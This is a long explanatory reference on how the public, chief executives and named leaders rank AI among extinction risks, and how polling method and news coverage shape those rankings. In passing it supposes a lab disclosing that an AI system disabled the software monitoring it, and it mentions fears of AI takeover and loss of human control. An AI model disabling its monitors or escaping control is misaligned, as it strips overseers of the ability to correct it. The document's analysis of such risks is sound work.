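# How Leaders and the Public Rank AI Among Extinction Risks, and How Headlines Affect the Ranking

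## What it means to rank AI among extinction risks

Pollsters, forecasters, business forums and medical commissions now regularly include artificial intelligence (AI) on their lists of things that could end humanity, beside nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and asteroid impacts. Its position ranges from near the top to near the bottom. The lists differ partly because people disagree about the risks, but a good deal of the difference comes from using the word "ranking" for several different measurements.

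Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a poll of 3,008 registered US voters taken between May 29 and June 3, 2026. In the poll, 27% of voters said AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not name AI as a top issue, so only about 2% of all voters did both. That means about 7% of the voters who expect extinction from AI treat it as a top issue, barely more than among everyone else.

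### Four things a ranking can measure

When someone calls AI "the biggest risk", most people probably take that to mean the most likely one. A ranking by probability orders threats by how likely each is to kill everyone. The 27% is only a loose measure of probability, because "likely" isn't given a number and AI isn't compared with any other threat.

How much people worry about a risk can differ from how likely they think it is. The Pew Research Center (2026) asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. In June 2026, 52% were more concerned than excited, up from 38% in December 2022. The share had already reached 52% by the summer of 2023 and has stayed within two points of that level since. But people may be concerned for reasons other than extinction. In the same survey, 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years.

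Another format is the pick-list question, which offers a fixed set of threats and lets respondents choose one or a few. If they can choose only one, the question records only the threat each person ranks first. Suppose every respondent believes that nuclear war has a 3% chance of ending humanity this century and AI a 2% chance. They all choose nuclear war and nobody chooses AI, although everyone considers it a serious danger. Conversely, someone who thinks every threat on the list is negligible, but AI slightly less so, chooses AI.

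Priority for action is what people want governments, companies or voters to deal with first. It depends partly on how soon people expect the problem to arrive and whether they think anything would help, and it usually means ranking AI against prices and immigration rather than asteroids. The 6% figure measures this kind of priority. Jain argued that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its impact in their own lives.

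Priority is close to salience, meaning how readily a subject comes to mind, but the two are not identical, and neither one measures how probable or how bad a person thinks something is. Some writers merge them. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, define salience as an issue's rank among the problems the public considers important. They describe the same gap that the voter poll shows: around 60% of people in various polls express concern about losing control of AI, yet people rank AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment when nobody prompts them. (Its authors work for campaign and policy groups that want the public to demand action on AI, so they have a stake in explaining why it has not.)

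Pollsters can keep these measurements separate by asking a different question for each. In April 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities (2023) asked 2,444 US adults separate questions about worry, the chance of extinction within 10 and 50 years, and the most likely existential threat. Most surveys ask only one or two of these questions, and headline writers then make claims about the ones that weren't asked.

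### Six questions to put to any ranking

1. Who answered, out of whom? The sampling frame is the full list of people from whom a pollster draws respondents or a journalist draws quotations. For voters, usable frames exist, of varying quality. The Harvard Harris Poll (2026) recruited 1,776 registered voters in July through web panels that people opt into, and weighted the answers to match the population. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) rests on a probability-based panel of 1,320 adults, which gives a firmer footing for statements about Americans in general. For "leaders" there is usually no agreed list at all, and whoever compiles the ranking decides who belongs.

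2. Which outcome? Extinction risk is the chance that an event or technology kills every human being. Existential risk is a wider class, which adds permanent collapse and permanent loss of human control. A plague that kills nine people in ten is neither, if the survivors eventually rebuild. A future in which humans live on under machines they can never again overrule is an existential catastrophe without being extinction. The choice of term can change the order, because loss of control adds a good deal to the case against AI and nothing to the case against asteroids.

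3. By when? A constant 1% chance per decade comes to about 4.9% over fifty years, so the same belief yields two quite different numbers. Many people in the field quote a "p(doom)", their probability that AI leads to extinction or a comparable disaster, and often attach neither a date nor a definition. Two such figures may not be comparable even when they match.

4. Against which comparators? A comparator is another threat against which someone ranks AI. AI's place depends on how many there are and what they are. According to Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollsters Find*, AI stood 29th among 39 issues in one survey of voters, though it had risen in importance more than any other. Twenty-ninth of 39 political issues says nothing about where the same voters would put AI in a list of six ways for humanity to end.

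5. In what answer format? The alternative to a pick-list is a free-recall question, which makes respondents name threats or problems themselves. Two polls from June 2026 show the contrast in form. For Puck's *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), likely voters chose the country's biggest issue from 16 options in random order. In the same week Napolitan News Service (2026) had 2,000 registered voters name the most important political issue in a few words of their own. The economy led with 32%, and even climate, at 1%, got its own line. AI did not. Any mentions of it sit in the 6% under "other" or inside a broader heading such as the economy. Free recall measures salience quite directly, but it is a poor guide to what people would answer if someone raised the subject.

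6. On which field dates? Field dates are the days on which a pollster collected the answers, as opposed to the day of publication. Gallup's *Government Still Leads as Nation's Top Problem* gives results from February 2–16, 2026, gathered before the United States and Israel struck Iran on February 28, though Gallup published them afterwards. Anyone who read those results as a response to the strikes would have been wrong. Long field periods blur things further: Annenberg's interviews ran from June 16 to July 19, and its report came out on August 10.

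### Ten leaders out of a hundred

The most damaging mistake is to ignore who answered and out of what group. In an invented group of 100 leaders, ten speak publicly about AI and extinction, and eight of those ten are alarmed. One newspaper writes that 80% of leaders who have spoken out fear extinction from AI. Another writes that only 8% of leaders have voiced such a fear. Both figures are correct, but they become misleading when a reader or the next newspaper drops the qualifying words and treats either one as the share of all leaders who are alarmed.

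That share is a base rate: the proportion of a defined group that holds a view, counted over the whole group and not only over those who spoke up. Nobody in the example knows it. If *q* is the alarmed share of the 90 silent leaders, the base rate is

0.08 + 0.9 × *q*.

If 10% of leaders have spoken publicly about AI and 80% of those are alarmed, the share of all leaders who are alarmed is still uncertain. It is 8% only if no silent leader is alarmed, and 80% only if silent leaders are alarmed at the same rate as those who spoke. If 10% of the silent leaders are alarmed, the share is 17%, and if 40% are, it is 44%. The public statements alone rule out very little, since they are consistent with any share from 8% to 98%.

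*q* could plausibly be high or low. People who consider a danger negligible have little reason to give speeches about it, and journalists have little reason to quote them if they do. Suppose 20 of the 100 leaders are alarmed, and eight of them (40%) speak, along with two of the other 80 (2.5%). The alarmed are then 16 times as likely to speak, so they make up 80% of the leaders quoted but only 20% of all 100. But a chief executive whose company sells AI may be alarmed and keep quiet for commercial reasons. Only a survey that includes the silent 90 can determine *q*, and only if enough of them reply.

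People neglect base rates even when they are told them. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman gave subjects short personality sketches and asked them to judge whether each described an engineer or a lawyer. Some subjects were told that the sketches came from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others were told the reverse. The odds that a given sketch describes an engineer should be 5.44 times as high in the first case, or (0.7/0.3)², but the two sets of subjects gave essentially the same answers. A vivid quotation from a famous executive plausibly works like the sketch, leading readers to ignore the other 90 leaders.

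### How news can move a ranking

Humans have never gone extinct, so there are no past cases to count. In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) described the availability heuristic: when counting is hard, people judge how frequent or probable something is by how easily instances come to mind. In one experiment, 152 people judged whether each of five letters, including K, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people said most of the letters were more common in first place. Words that begin with K are easier to think of than words with K in third place.

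Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people judge the likelihood of an event that seems unprecedented by building a story that leads to it from the present. The event seems probable if the story is compelling, and close to impossible if no reasonable story comes to mind. Their example was a film about an accidental thermonuclear war, which can make such a war seem more likely to viewers. They offered this as common experience and did not test it. The idea still fits AI well, because a detailed newspaper account of a machine takeover gives readers a ready-made story.

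The best-known evidence that news coverage contributes to misjudgements of risk concerns ordinary deaths. *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) reports a study in which students and members of the League of Women Voters compared pairs drawn from 41 causes of death. Stroke killed 85% more Americans than all accidents together, but only 20% of the students picked stroke as the more likely cause of death. The researchers also examined 184 days of the local newspaper in Eugene, Oregon. Homicide was 23% less frequent than suicide, but the paper reported it 9.6 times as often. In another experiment, subjects who were told about likely sources of error, including uneven news coverage, still could not correct for them.

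Textbooks have repeated this claim for decades, but only half of it has held up. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, reanalysed the original data together with two later datasets from Germany and Switzerland. In all three, the media over-reported dramatic causes of death and under-reported quiet ones. People's own estimates showed the same bias only in the American data from the 1970s. In every dataset, the number of deaths from each cause that people could recall among their family, friends and acquaintances predicted their estimates. People apparently discount what they know only from the media when they have better information.

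No one knows anyone who died in an extinction, so people have nothing better than headlines to judge the risk by. Pachur's result is therefore less reassuring about extinction than about tornadoes or diabetes, although it does count against the assumption that every scary headline raises the probability people would state. The study covers the frequencies of known causes of death and leaves open how people judge unprecedented ones.

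Agenda-setting is the influence of news coverage on which issues people consider important, whatever they believe about those issues. During the 1968 presidential campaign, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, what concerned them most, and compared the answers with the news available to those voters. The issues ranked in much the same order in both. In a later review, *The Agenda-Setting Role of the Mass Media*, McCombs counted more than 300 studies since then and reported that the correlation between the media's ranking of issues and the public's was usually +0.50 or higher.

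A correlation cannot show whether editors lead their readers, since editors also follow them. An international comparison described in the University of Kansas' *Study shows how media's influence on public opinion varies by country* (2018) found a statistically significant link in only six nations. McCombs himself said that coverage influences people only if they find it relevant, and pointed to the Clinton–Lewinsky scandal as a case where saturation coverage failed to sway the public. For some years, people may not have found coverage of extinction from AI relevant either. Trippenbach and colleagues observed in late 2025 that three years of prominent warnings had produced no mass mobilisation, and that web searches for "AI extinction" had stayed extremely low.

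Experiments can test whether news coverage drives public attention or follows it. King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, persuaded 48 mostly small US outlets to publish stories on agreed subjects on dates the researchers picked at random. Over the week, the stories increased national Twitter discussion of the broad policy area by a total of about 63% of a normal day's volume. This shows that coverage causes more discussion, but people can post more about a subject without thinking it more likely or more urgent.

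### When attention distorts

Distortion, in a narrow sense, happens when attention changes AI's rank without any new evidence about the risk. The closest to a pure case is a television experiment. In *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs*, Iyengar, Peters and Kinder (1982) showed residents of New Haven, Connecticut, what looked like recordings of the previous evening's news. For one group, they had inserted about eighteen minutes of old stories about weaknesses in US defence over four days. Although nothing about American defence had changed that week, it rose from sixth to second among eight national problems in that group. Its rank did not change in the control group.

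The groups had only 13 and 15 people, but a second experiment found similar results for defence and pollution. It found no effect for inflation, which viewers had rated 18.5 out of 20 for importance before they saw any broadcasts. Inflation therefore had little room to rise, whereas AI, at 6%, has much more.

Even in this case, some viewers presumably learned new facts, because they had missed the inserted stories when the networks first aired them. News often contains real evidence. If a laboratory discloses that one of its systems disabled the software meant to monitor it, a reader who then ranks AI higher is responding to that evidence. A tenth article about the same disclosure adds almost no evidence, yet it may still change how people rank AI. An insider's warning falls somewhere between the two, and its value as evidence depends on what the insider knows that outsiders do not. Tversky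 and Kahneman said that availability, or ease of recall, is usually a sound clue to frequency, because common things do come to mind more easily. It misleads when something other than frequency makes things easy to recall.

Applying the test requires asking the same question in the same words before and after the burst of attention, and knowing what new information came out in between. It also requires tracking opinion of the other risks. When respondents pick from a list, AI can gain several points because a ceasefire made nuclear war look remote, even if nobody's opinion of AI has changed. A rise in a risk's priority also does not prove that people think it has become more likely. Iyengar and colleagues measured how important viewers considered defence, but did not measure how likely they thought an attack was.

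The test also addresses only why a ranking changed, not whether it became more accurate. Attention without new evidence could move a neglected danger closer to its correct rank, and nobody knows the correct ranking of extinction risks. Tversky and Kahneman granted that the true probability of a unique event is unknowable, but they argued that the shortcuts people use still bias their estimates in knowable ways, so one can sometimes tell whether a judgement is likely to be too high or too low.

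## What named leaders have signed and said about AI and extinction

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that does research and advocacy on large-scale dangers from AI, published a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be ..." Many claims that leaders rank AI with nuclear war come from this sentence.

The Center for AI Safety deliberately kept its *Statement on AI Risk* short. It wrote in the preamble that people find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a succinct text might make it easier. A longer text would also have given each potential signatory more to object to. The Center also wanted experts who took these risks seriously to know how many others did.

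More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed the statement by the day of publication, according to *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023). They included the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, also signed. Other signatories included Bill Gates, the philosopher Daniel Dennett, the climate writer Bill McKibben, a former chairman of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the musician Grimes. The politicians who signed included Ted Lieu, a sitting US congressman, and two former national leaders, Kersti Kaljulaid of Estonia and Baburam Bhattarai of Nepal.

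The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists executives from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as signatories, and says that leaders from Meta had not signed. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) identifies Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, as the most prominent of them. One research scientist at Meta did sign. The Decoder's *Existential risk* reports that Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of the AI industry, had not signed either.

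A missing name is weak evidence of disagreement, because the list doesn't show whom the Center asked to sign. Someone who isn't on it may have refused, never heard of it, or shared the worry but preferred to stay quiet.

### What "alongside" commits a signatory to

Anyone who signs the sentence accepts that AI could cause human extinction, that the chance is large enough to matter, and that people can reduce it. They also accept that the world should make reducing it a priority of the same general kind as preventing pandemics and nuclear war.

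The sentence contains no probability, date or ranking of risks. One signatory might put the chance of extinction this century at 1% from AI and 5% from nuclear war, another might reverse the two numbers, and both could sign honestly. The sentence also contains no policy, so people who want to halt AI development can sign it alongside people who plan to build the most powerful system in the world next year and want more money for safety research.

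The sentence also compares different levels of harm, which readers can easily miss. It refers to *extinction* from AI but describes pandemics and nuclear war only as "societal-scale risks". A pandemic that kills twenty million people is a societal-scale disaster but comes nowhere near extinction. A signatory could therefore believe that AI is the only one of the three that could kill everyone, or that extinction from AI is less likely than a pandemic or nuclear war.

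People who retold the sentence made it more definite, starting with the Center itself, whose press release was headlined "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War". Roose wrote in the *New York Times* that the signatories considered AI a risk "on a par with" pandemics and nuclear wars. The Decoder wrote that extreme AI risks should be taken as seriously as nuclear war. "On a par" ranks AI level with the other risks, whereas the original word, "alongside", can mean only that they all need attention.

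David Moss of Rethink Priorities made much the same point about the public. He suggested that some people may take the sentence to mean that AI is as important as the other risks, while others may take it to mean that AI belongs in roughly the same class, or merely that it should have some place in a general portfolio of risks. Each reading would give AI a different rank, and no one has established which one most signatories had in mind.

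### How the public answered the same sentence

On June 2 and 3, 2023, days after the statement appeared, Rethink Priorities polled American adults about it through Prolific, an online panel. After attention checks, the pollsters had 2,407 usable answers. Prolific's members are not representative of the country, so the pollsters modelled how answers varied with age, sex, race, income, education, party and state, and used the model to estimate how the US population would have answered.

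An estimated 59% of adults agreed with the statement, 26% disagreed and 12% were neutral. When asked instead whether they supported or opposed it, an estimated 58% supported it and 22% opposed it. Adults aged 18 to 24 were the most likely to disagree, though a majority of them were still in favour.

A respondent can easily agree that a danger should be "a" priority when nobody has asked which other priorities to drop. In the same poll, 68% said they worried "only a little bit" or not at all about negative effects of AI in their daily lives. Rethink Priorities itself warned that people who agreed with the statement might not support specific policies that would make AI a comparable priority in practice.

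The poll also asked people to estimate, as a percentage, how likely AI is to cause human extinction by 2100. The average answer was 26%, the median was 15%, and the most common answer was about 1%. An estimated 13% of adults would say exactly zero. A reporter could, more or less honestly, present any of these figures as what Americans think. The format of the question also matters. In April, when the same organisation offered a scale of words instead of a blank for a number, an estimated 66% chose "not at all likely". The two polls used different time horizons, so the wording cannot explain the whole gap. Two months of news probably can't either, because answers to the worry question barely changed between April and June.

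To find out why some people rejected the statement, Rethink Priorities recruited a new sample of 1,101 Americans and asked them to explain their answers. Two researchers coded the comments of the 342 who disagreed. The most common theme, in 36% of those comments, was that other priorities mattered more. Many respondents named pandemics and nuclear war, both mentioned in the statement, and climate change came up particularly often even though it wasn't. Younger respondents gave this reason more often than older ones (43.3% versus 27.8%).

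A further 23.4% wrote that AI would not cause extinction, and 21.6% that it was not a threat yet. Only 8.8% argued that people would keep AI under control, and 2.9% dismissed the idea as science fiction. A comment could count under several themes. Some people who rejected the extinction risk still thought AI needed careful watching.

The 36% is a share of those who disagreed. If the follow-up sample resembled the first one, it would come to about 9% of all adults (0.36 × 0.26). That estimate is rough because the follow-up was small and unweighted, and Moss warned against comparing its percentages with the earlier poll. People may also have come up with their stated reasons afterwards. Still, a single "disagree" option combines a ranking ("other priorities matter more") with a judgement of probability ("AI will not cause extinction"). Someone who chose it may consider AI quite dangerous and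 object only to listing it alongside the other risks in the statement.

Readers of the follow-up argued over whether the Center should have added climate change to the statement. One said leaving it out was probably the statement's biggest problem. Another guessed that including it would put off people on the right, who dislike the subject, and people on the left, who would feel the comparison belittled it, but neither reader had data.

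### Lists of p(doom) figures

Reporters who want something more specific than a signature tend to ask for a numerical estimate of the risk, and several writers have compiled the answers. Rethink Priorities cited one such list, by the blogger Scott Alexander, in its report on the June 2023 poll. The estimates range from 2% for the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and 3% for the philosopher William MacAskill to more than 90% for Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI for decades. Rethink Priorities gave no dates for these three estimates.

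In August, Fortune (2026) printed two well-known estimates side by side. Hinton gives a 10% to 20% chance of human extinction within three decades, and Amodei gives a 25% chance that the future goes "really, really badly". The magazine's writer explained in brackets that this meant our existence, but Amodei's phrase is broader and would also cover a permanent dictatorship run with AI, in which billions of people were still alive. His estimate also has no deadline, so it can't be compared with Hinton's, although readers who see the two together will naturally conclude that Amodei is more worried.

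A few people have given both a probability and a time frame. In AI Impacts' *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence*, Krakovna, a Google DeepMind research scientist who signed the 2023 statement, put the chance of AI causing human extinction over the next 15 years at about 10%. Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind research scientist, told a summit in New Delhi in October 2026 that AI had a one in three chance of killing humanity within ten years, according to EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI's 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026).

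Figures with a stated horizon can at least be put on a common scale. If someone gives a probability *p* over *T* years, and the danger is the same in every year, the chance per decade is

1 − (1 − *p*)^(10/*T*).

| Who | Figure as given | Outcome | Horizon | Chance per decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | 10–20% | Extinction | 30 years | 3.5–7.2% |
| Krakovna | about 10% | Extinction | 15 years | 6.8% |
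| Turner | one in three | AI kills humanity | 10 years | 33% |
| Amodei | 25% | Future goes "really, really badly" | None given | Cannot be calculated |
| Yudkowsky | over 90% | Extinction | None given | Cannot be calculated |

If the danger is constant over time, Krakovna's 10% lies near the top of Hinton's range, although it looks like the bottom. That assumption is certainly wrong in detail, since most people who worry about AI expect the risk to be concentrated around the arrival of particular systems. But adding or averaging the raw numbers requires worse assumptions.

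Most lists also omit the condition attached to an estimate. Turner told the summit that the outcome depends on what people do next, and he proposed slowing the largest training runs. He may have meant one in three as the risk if the companies carry on as they are, or he may have already allowed for some chance that they listen to him. The same person should give a higher figure when assuming no change of course than when assuming a reasonable response.

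The larger problem with these lists is that they tend to leave out people who give no number or a very small one. Lila Ibrahim signed the 2023 statement as Google DeepMind's chief operating officer. When Fortune asked for her estimate in 2026, she said that the chance was not zero and that anything beyond that would be a guess. She also thought it would be irresponsible not to talk about existential risk. Her answer may well be more careful than most of the numbers, but it can't be listed as a percentage. Turner's answer, in contrast, became a headline. People who consider the danger negligible have little reason to work out whether it is 0.1% or 0.01%, and editors have little reason to print either figure.

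High figures can therefore dominate a list even if every expert is honest and every journalist accurate, as alarmed leaders dominated the quotations in the invented group of 100. The list is still a good record of who has said what, and a reader can use it to check, for example, whether a particular executive has changed position. But it cannot show what experts in general believe, which requires asking a defined group and counting the unremarkable answers too. Rethink Priorities noted that the median in one survey of AI researchers was around 5–10%, far below the most quoted figures.

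### Fifteen leaders and what they have said

The same discipline can be applied to leaders, if the group is fixed before anyone looks up the quotations. Take the heads of eight leading AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI, xAI, Alibaba and Moonshot) and the leaders of the G7 countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan). That makes fifteen people. Each falls under one of four codes:

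- ranks AI at or above another extinction threat;
- calls AI an extinction risk without ranking it;
- dismisses the risk;
- has nothing on record that a search could find.

Leaders' posts matter as much as the people who hold them, and at least two changed hands in the summer of 2026. Andy Burnham became Britain's prime minister on July 20 (Knox, 2026, *Andy Burnham appointed Britain's new prime minister*) and was still in office in late October (Petrov, 2026, *UK Politics Explained, Who Holds Power in 2026*). In August, Nolan (2026) reported the change at Google DeepMind in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*. Hassabis became chair, and Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the chief technology officer, took over the leadership, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish engineer named to lead Google DeepMind*.

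The count below is original to this reference and covers only five of the fifteen leaders: Altman, Amodei, Kavukcuoglu, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI, and Donald Trump. The other ten remain uncoded. The code "nothing on record" would be wrong for them because it means that a search found nothing, and nobody has searched for their statements here.

Three of the five leaders are easy to classify because Altman, Amodei and Suleyman all signed the 2023 statement, Suleyman as head of his previous company, Inflection AI. If the statement's word "alongside" is not a ranking, all three belong under the second code.

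This count found no statement by Kavukcuoglu about extinction. The Royal Academy of Engineering interviewed him around the time of Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023 and asked him about the risks of advanced AI and whether any perspectives on them were missing. He talked about misuse, choosing the right applications and the need for good evaluations. He said that AI is in many respects like any other technology, and that its impact depends mainly on how people use it. He did not deny that AI could cause extinction. His name is not among the signatories that the Center for AI Safety displays first on its page, but hundreds of others signed too, so this is only weak evidence that he didn't sign.

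### Trump in the autumn of 2026

The remarks of the fifth leader, Trump, changed several times within two months. On September 12, Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development, and Altman and Elon Musk supported him. The next day, Ingham (2026) reported in *Trump rejects calls to slow AI as Amodei urges global limits* that Trump had played down the risks and rejected a slowdown, but accepted that guardrails could be added.

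By Monday Trump had dropped even that concession. RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026) recounts six Truth Social posts in which he called the idea that AI would take over and destroy humanity a hoax, "even wilder" than the investigations into his links with Russia or what he called the global warming scam. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) also quotes his claim, made the same day, that his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. Someone can reject the idea that AI will cause extinction and still believe that it does harm, so a coder studying extinction has to code the two beliefs separately.

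A week later, on September 21, Trump was still assuring people that robots would not attack them any time soon, according to Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026). On September 29, he announced that he and the leaders of several AI companies had signed an accord that provides for internal and external reviews of the technology. He described this as the companies policing themselves, according to Scripps News' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

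In November Trump's tone softened further in an interview with the CBS programme *60 Minutes*. Reuters covered it in *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026), and the Chinese news site 凤凰网 relayed the details in *特朗普称AI风险可控 不介意设监管护栏但不愿落后中国* (2026). The interviewer asked whether the United States should accept the risks of AI to stay ahead of China. Trump replied that the dangers were manageable, that he didn't mind guardrails and that he would work with Democrats on safeguards, so long as the country did not end up a distant second to China. He did not specify the safeguards.

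His attitude to rules has plainly changed, but his words don't show that he now thinks AI might end humanity. Someone who thinks extinction is possible but preventable could say "manageable", and so could someone who still thinks extinction is a hoax and has hacking or job losses in mind. His clearest statement about extinction itself is still the one of September 14, so he is coded as "dismisses the risk", though with less confidence than in September.

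### What the count gives

| Code | Leaders | Share of the five | Share without "nothing on record" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks AI at or above another extinction threat | None | 0% | 0% |
| Calls AI an extinction risk without ranking it | Altman, Amodei, Suleyman | 60% | 75% |
| Dismisses the risk | Trump | 20% | 25% |
| Nothing on record | Kavukcuoglu | 20% | – |

A writer who prefers the "on a par" reading would move Altman, Amodei and Suleyman up a row. The headline could then be that three in four leaders who have taken a position rank AI with nuclear war. On the strict reading, none of them do. The same three signatures would support either headline, depending on how the writer reads one preposition.

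The shares also depend on how and when the leaders are counted. If Trump's November remarks count as withdrawing his September ones without stating a new position on extinction, he joins Kavukcuoglu in the last row, and 100% of those with a recorded position call AI an extinction risk. A count in July 2026 would have included Hassabis instead of Kavukcuoglu, and four of the five leaders would have been signatories. The share of signatories then fell from 80% to 60% because of a reshuffle at one company, although nobody had changed their mind.

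These five are also not a fair sample of the fifteen, because three of them were included for signatures that are famous and easy to find. Three of the fifteen (20%) have put their names to the view that AI is an extinction risk, and only Trump has rejected it, so the share who hold it, publicly or privately, could be anywhere from 20% to 93% (14 of 15). Musk would probably raise the minimum to 27%. ABC News lists him among the technology leaders who want more government oversight of AI, but a call for oversight or a slowdown is not a statement about extinction, so classifying him properly would require his own words on the subject.

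In September, the UN's human rights chief warned of "unprecedented risks" from AI, and China's minister of state security called it a danger to national security, RTL Today reported. Neither phrase refers to extinction, so neither is evidence that the man who used it fears AI could end humanity.

### Are the warnings advertising?

Three of the four leaders with a recorded position run organisations that build AI. Since 2023, critics have accused executives like these of talking about doom because they benefit from it. There are two versions of this accusation.

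One is about advertising. A company that warns that its technology could overpower humanity is also telling investors and customers that the technology is extraordinarily powerful. Amodei's September essay shows how hard it is to separate the warning from the advertising. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet and causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That is an alarming warning, but an investor can also read it as a forecast by the head of an AI company of how fast its product is improving.

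The other version is that the executives want regulation, but only of a kind they can accept. Reviews, licences and reporting rules cost a large company a small part of its budget but can put a small competitor out of business, so an established developer that helps to write them may end up with fewer rivals. Critics can point to the accord of September 29, which came two weeks after the companies asked for government help and which the president himself described as self-policing. But Trump had leaned towards self-regulation all along, as 凤凰网 noted, so the accord may reflect his preferences more than the companies'.

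One reply is that most signatories had no AI to sell. Of the 50 people whom the Center for AI Safety features on its page, 20 give an AI developer as their affiliation. The other 30 are mostly professors, along with a congressman, a former UN official and several specialists in climate or nuclear weapons. This is a good argument against the view that the whole statement was a sales campaign. It is a weaker defense of Altman or Amodei, since an executive can have commercial reasons for signing a document that a climate scientist signs out of worry. Professors have interests too, as some advise companies, and alarm can bring them grants and attention. Self-interest is a less convincing explanation for people who have left the companies. Turner no longer works for Google DeepMind, and Jacob Coxon gave up a job at Anthropic in September 2026 when he warned of extinction.

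Another reply is that warnings can cost money. ABC News reported that stocks slipped when markets opened on the Monday after Amodei's essay, at the prospect of slower data centre construction. The Pentagon has also tried to label Anthropic a security risk, and officials temporarily banned one of its more advanced models. No one has shown that the government did this because the company talked about extinction, but these conflicts make Anthropic a poor example of a firm that has captured its regulator.

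Trump asked when in the history of business the leaders of an industry had called for regulation that would drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy. He meant this as a reason for suspicion, but a simpler explanation is that the executives mean what they say. A critic could reply that the executives expect the rules to bankrupt other companies instead.

Leaders can also have a commercial interest in playing down the risks. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, has called the risks of AI overblown, and he and Trump agreed during a recorded phone call on September 14 that there was too much alarmism about AI. Nvidia sells chips for data centres, so a slowdown would hurt its business. Anyone who discounts Amodei's warning because of what Anthropic sells should discount Huang's reassurance for the same reason.

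If some leaders warn of doom because it is good marketing, a public warning from someone with a product to sell is weaker evidence of what that person believes. Take again the invented group of 100 leaders, in which 20 are alarmed and 8 of those speak up. If 20% of the other 80 issue warnings they don't believe, there are 16 insincere warnings and 8 sincere ones, so only a third are sincere. But the number of alarmed leaders is still 20, so the marketing charge, even if entirely correct, does not show that the danger is small or that the executives are calm.

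Two kinds of evidence are better than the motives of a few famous men. The first is a warning that would burden the speaker's own company if heeded, which deserves more weight than one that requires nothing of anyone. By that test, Amodei's call to slow down, which would bind Anthropic too, counts for more than his 2023 signature. The second is a survey of chief executives across business, including those who had not volunteered an opinion, such as the poll Yale conducted two weeks after the statement.

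## The 2023 Yale poll of chief executives

On June 12, 2023, Jeffrey Sonnenfeld, a management professor at Yale, held an online summit for chief executives and polled them about AI. He shared the results exclusively with CNN. Egan reported in *42% of CEOs say AI could destroy humanity* that 119 chief executives responded and that Sonnenfeld found their answers "pretty dark and alarming".

The 42% combines two answers. CNN gave only percentages, but the total of 119 respondents is enough to estimate how many people chose each one.

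| Answer | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| AI could destroy humanity in five years | 8% | about 10 |
| AI could destroy humanity in ten years | 34% | about 40 |
| That could never happen, and they are "not worried" | 58% | about 69 |

Egan paraphrased the question instead of quoting it. If his paraphrase is complete, an executive who thought AI could destroy humanity in thirty years had no suitable answer and may have chosen "never". The 58% may therefore include people who had not ruled extinction out. The 42% is just as imprecise, because "could" covers any probability above zero. It would include both someone who put the chance at one in a thousand and someone who put it at one in two.

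The outcome is also vague. "Destroy humanity" most naturally means extinction, but Egan also wrote of an "existential threat" and of how dangerous AI is to civilisation. An executive who imagined a collapse with many survivors could have given the same answer as one who imagined everyone dead.

A separate question asked whether people overstate the danger, and two reporters gave opposite accounts of the result. According to Egan, 42% of the executives said the potential catastrophe of AI was overstated and 58% said it was not. *At Yale CEO Event Honoring Steven Spielberg, Little Consensus On AI Future*, an article in the trade magazine Chief Executive, reports that 42% said AI could have catastrophic implications and 58% said it could not.

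If Egan is right, at least 16% of the executives said both that AI could never destroy humanity and that the potential catastrophe was not overstated (58 + 58 − 100, assuming everyone answered both questions). These answers don't necessarily conflict, since a catastrophe can fall well short of extinction. Egan's version is probably correct, although the magazine's is simpler because the same 42% could have given the worried answer to both questions. The poll also asked whether the *opportunity* of AI was overstated, and 13% said it was. If the question about catastrophe had the same form, a reporter could easily have mistaken "yes, it is overstated" for "yes, it could be catastrophic".

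### Who the 119 were

CNN named Doug McMillon of Walmart and James Quincey of Coca-Cola among the respondents, but nobody published any individual's answers. According to Chief Executive, McMillon told the summit that with AI, his company often felt limited only by its imagination, yet a reader who saw his name among the respondents could easily think he expects the end of the world.

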